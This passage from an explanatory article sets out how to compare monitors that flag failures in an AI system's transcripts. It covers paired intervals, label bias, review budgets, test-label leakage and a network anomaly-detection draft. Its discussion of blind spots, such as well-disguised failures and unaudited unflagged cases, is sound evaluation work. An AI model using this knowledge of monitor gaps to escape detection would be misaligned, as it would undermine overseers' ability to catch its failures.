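| Pair | Caught only by the first | Caught only by the second | Difference | Paired 95% interval | Interval if treated as separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 10 | 10 | −1 to 21 | −3 to 23 |
| A and C | 32 | 27 | 5 | −10 to 20 | −8 to 18 |
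| C and B | 29 | 24 | 5 | −9 to 19 | −8 to 18 |

Pairing narrows the interval for A and B, which tend to catch the same failures, and widens it for A and C, which tend to catch different ones. All three paired intervals include zero, so even the correct ranking is weakly supported as a prediction. If the proportions stayed the same, slightly more traffic would separate A from B, but separating A from C would take about nine times the current traffic, or 90,000 transcripts.

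Medical researchers plan for this. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* compared three screening tests by the ratios of their true-positive and false-positive rates, with 95% intervals. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 60% to 80% at a prevalence of 0.8%, the researchers needed more than 25,500 participants. The company is trying to detect smaller gaps, of five and ten points, with only 10,000 transcripts.

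The study also reports absolute recall, assuming that a woman who tests negative on all three tests almost certainly has no disease. If the company assumed the same about cases that none of its monitors flagged, it would be wrong about five failures, and perhaps many more if some were well disguised.

Running every monitor on every transcript may be too expensive. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* analyses a cheaper design, in which each person gets one of two tests at random and gets the other only if the first is positive. The company could randomly send half its transcripts to A and half to C, then run the other monitor on whatever the first one flagged. C flags 28 of the 60 failures that A flags (47%), and A flags 28 of the 55 that C flags (51%). Dividing 47% by 51% gives C's recall relative to A's, 0.92. With half the transcripts in each group, the actual counts would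 be about half as large, so the interval would be wider.

Intervals and significance tests don't protect against bad labels. On the pool of A and B, B caught 24 known failures that C missed, and C caught four that B missed. The paired interval for B's lead is 11 to 29 catches, and McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, gives a p-value of about 0.0002, but the conclusion that B is better than C is wrong. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* models this problem in a screening trial, from the viewpoints of an all-knowing observer and of an investigator who sees disease only where the trial detects it. The investigator can choose the worse test.

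The interval will also be too narrow if many failures have a common cause. Larroche notes that all the labelled attack events in his second dataset belong to one simulated intrusion and almost all come from the same computer. A detector that recognises this computer gets hundreds of events right at once. If 30 of its failures came from one faulty tool, the company should treat them as a group when it calculates the interval.

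### Comparing monitors at the same review budget

A, B and C are easy to compare because each flags 90 transcripts. Suppose B's developers lower its threshold so that it flags 180 and catches 65 failures. B's recall is now 65%, higher than A's 60%, but its flagged transcripts take 15 hours to read instead of seven and a half. To compare the two fairly, the company should either count only B's 90 highest-scoring transcripts or lower A's threshold so that it also flags 180.

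Using the same rule to set every monitor's threshold doesn't guarantee equal workloads. One common rule sets the threshold at the highest score among a set of harmless cases kept aside. If new harmless cases resemble the old ones, each exceeds that threshold with probability 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of cases kept aside. The company would therefore expect about 10 false alarms from its 9,900 harmless transcripts if it kept aside 999 cases, but 99 if it kept aside only 99. When Moon and colleagues shrank this set for one trained detector, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the detector hadn't changed.

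An average over all thresholds can hide how well a detector performs on the number of items reviewers can check. Moon and colleagues use attack detection precision (ADP), a score that is higher when a detector ranks at least one item from each attack above the false alarms. On one computer, the detector Kairos had a higher average ADP than the detector Orthrus, 0.154 against 0.120. But all ten trained copies of Orthrus found every attack within their top 100 items, compared with four of the five copies of Kairos. With so few copies, neither difference is conclusive.

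On another computer's records, the number of alerts a detector needed, on average, to reach every attack ranged from 24 to about 46,600, depending almost entirely on how the evaluator ordered items with equal scores. The tie-breaking rule therefore belongs in the report.

### Fixing the rules before anyone sees the labels

An evaluator who has seen the labels can choose a threshold, a measure or a version of a monitor that happens to do well on them. Moon and colleagues found that four of the nine published implementations they inspected used test labels directly to choose a version or a threshold. To measure the effect, they trained 40 copies of each of four configurations and saved each copy at seven points. They then compared the average ADP of the versions that did best on the test labels with that of the last saved versions:

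| Computer and detector | Version chosen with test labels | Last saved version |
|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 |

The scores fell by around half, but Orthrus stayed ahead on one computer and Velox on the other. But the order can also change. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) compared rankings of 21 graph anomaly detectors with and without access to test labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.65, so roughly one pair in six switched order, and the top three changed too.

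The rules should also state which labels people may correct later. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers of a model that screens prompts for harmful content rechecked 1,420 of its apparent mistakes. They decided that the benchmark's label was wrong in 731 of them, or 51.5%, and recalculated the model's scores. Many of those labels may have been wrong, but rechecking only a model's apparent mistakes, a form of discrepant resolution, can only raise its score. The paper calls the corrected figures a conservative lower bound, but this procedure doesn't justify that description. A fair comparison with a rival would require rechecking the rival's apparent mistakes in the same way, and rechecking randomly chosen labels would be better still.

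Before the review starts, the company should write down the definition of a failure, the number of flags per monitor, the main measure, and how it will treat ties, unread flags and undecided cases. It should also keep a copy of each monitor as it was on that date.

### What a draft for network operators asks for

Network engineers have the same problem with detectors of faults and outages. *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026) proposes rules for comparing them. It is one person's Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It isn't a standard, and it expires in March 2027 unless renewed or replaced. An IETF working group has adopted a related document, *Network Anomaly Detection Framework* (Graf et al., 2026), but that is also still a draft. According to Anjum, the framework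 document reports 20 monitored disruptions and 52 false alarms without giving any way to judge whether that is good.

The proposal requires evaluators to fix the true labels before the evaluation begins, from either a recorded schedule of planted faults or confirmed investigations of past incidents. Its main demands for disclosure are:

- the exact set of cases, the share labelled abnormal, and the version of the dataset;
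- how the evaluator labelled the period just after a fault, when the network is still recovering;
- how the evaluator set the thresholds, and whether labelled faults were available for this;
- the size and date range of the labelled history, when the labels come from past incidents;
- the score of a trivial detector that flags everything.

The last item is needed because a detector can get a misleadingly high F1 score by flagging everything. Its F1 is then 2p/(1 + p), where p is the prevalence. In the study behind the draft, that score was 0.582, and three of eight detectors scored almost exactly the same even though their AUROCs were only 0.17 to 0.22. At the company's prevalence of 1%, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.02.

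The draft also requires evaluators to state what a label means when there are several sources of data. Suppose a planted fault slows the network but leaves no trace in the logs, and a detector that reads only the logs raises no alarm. This counts as a miss if the evaluator labels every source abnormal throughout the fault, but as a correct answer if the evaluator labels only the sources where the fault was visible. The draft allows either choice, but not both in one report. The company's equivalent is a failure that shows up in the system logs but not in the transcript.

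According to the draft, the number of missed faults counted on a live network is a lower bound, because a miss leaves no record until a user complains. Results from live use alone are therefore not enough, under the draft, to show that a detector is ready. The draft also warns against claiming that a ranking holds elsewhere. The best detector in the study had an AUROC of 0.96 on the main dataset but only 0.33 to 0.52 on one that another team collected.

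The list of reporting requirements in the draft's August version, *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection*, omits which detectors helped to produce the labels. Confirmed incidents often begin with an alarm, so a detector that has been in service for years may have supplied most of the cases used to score its replacement.

### Questions for someone else's comparison

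A reader who comes across a ranking of monitors can put these questions to it:

1. Who chose the cases? If the monitors' flags determined what people reviewed, find out how many of each monitor's flags they read. In the company's first comparison, reviewers read all 90 from A, all 90 from B and 30 from C, which is enough to calculate the bounds.
2. Who labelled them? For people, look for the number of readers per case and how they settled disagreements. For a language model, look for its error rates on each monitor's flags, and check whether any of the monitors runs on the same model.
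3. What could the labellers see? If they saw one monitor's flags or explanations, its false alarms may have become failures in the reference set, along with those of any monitor that resembles it.
4. Which monitors contributed? A monitor contributes if it put cases into the pool, voted on the labels, or proposed evidence to the reviewers. Compare contributors with one another, and expect newcomers to look worse than they are.
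5. What share of the unflagged cases did anyone audit, and did chance select them? If the answer is none, the report can support relative recall but not a claim that a monitor catches 86% of failures.

Many reports won't answer all five questions. Moon and colleagues record an undocumented procedure as "not established", which they distinguish from a violation. A ranking with unanswered questions may still be right, and asking for the flags that nobody read is often the quickest way to find out.
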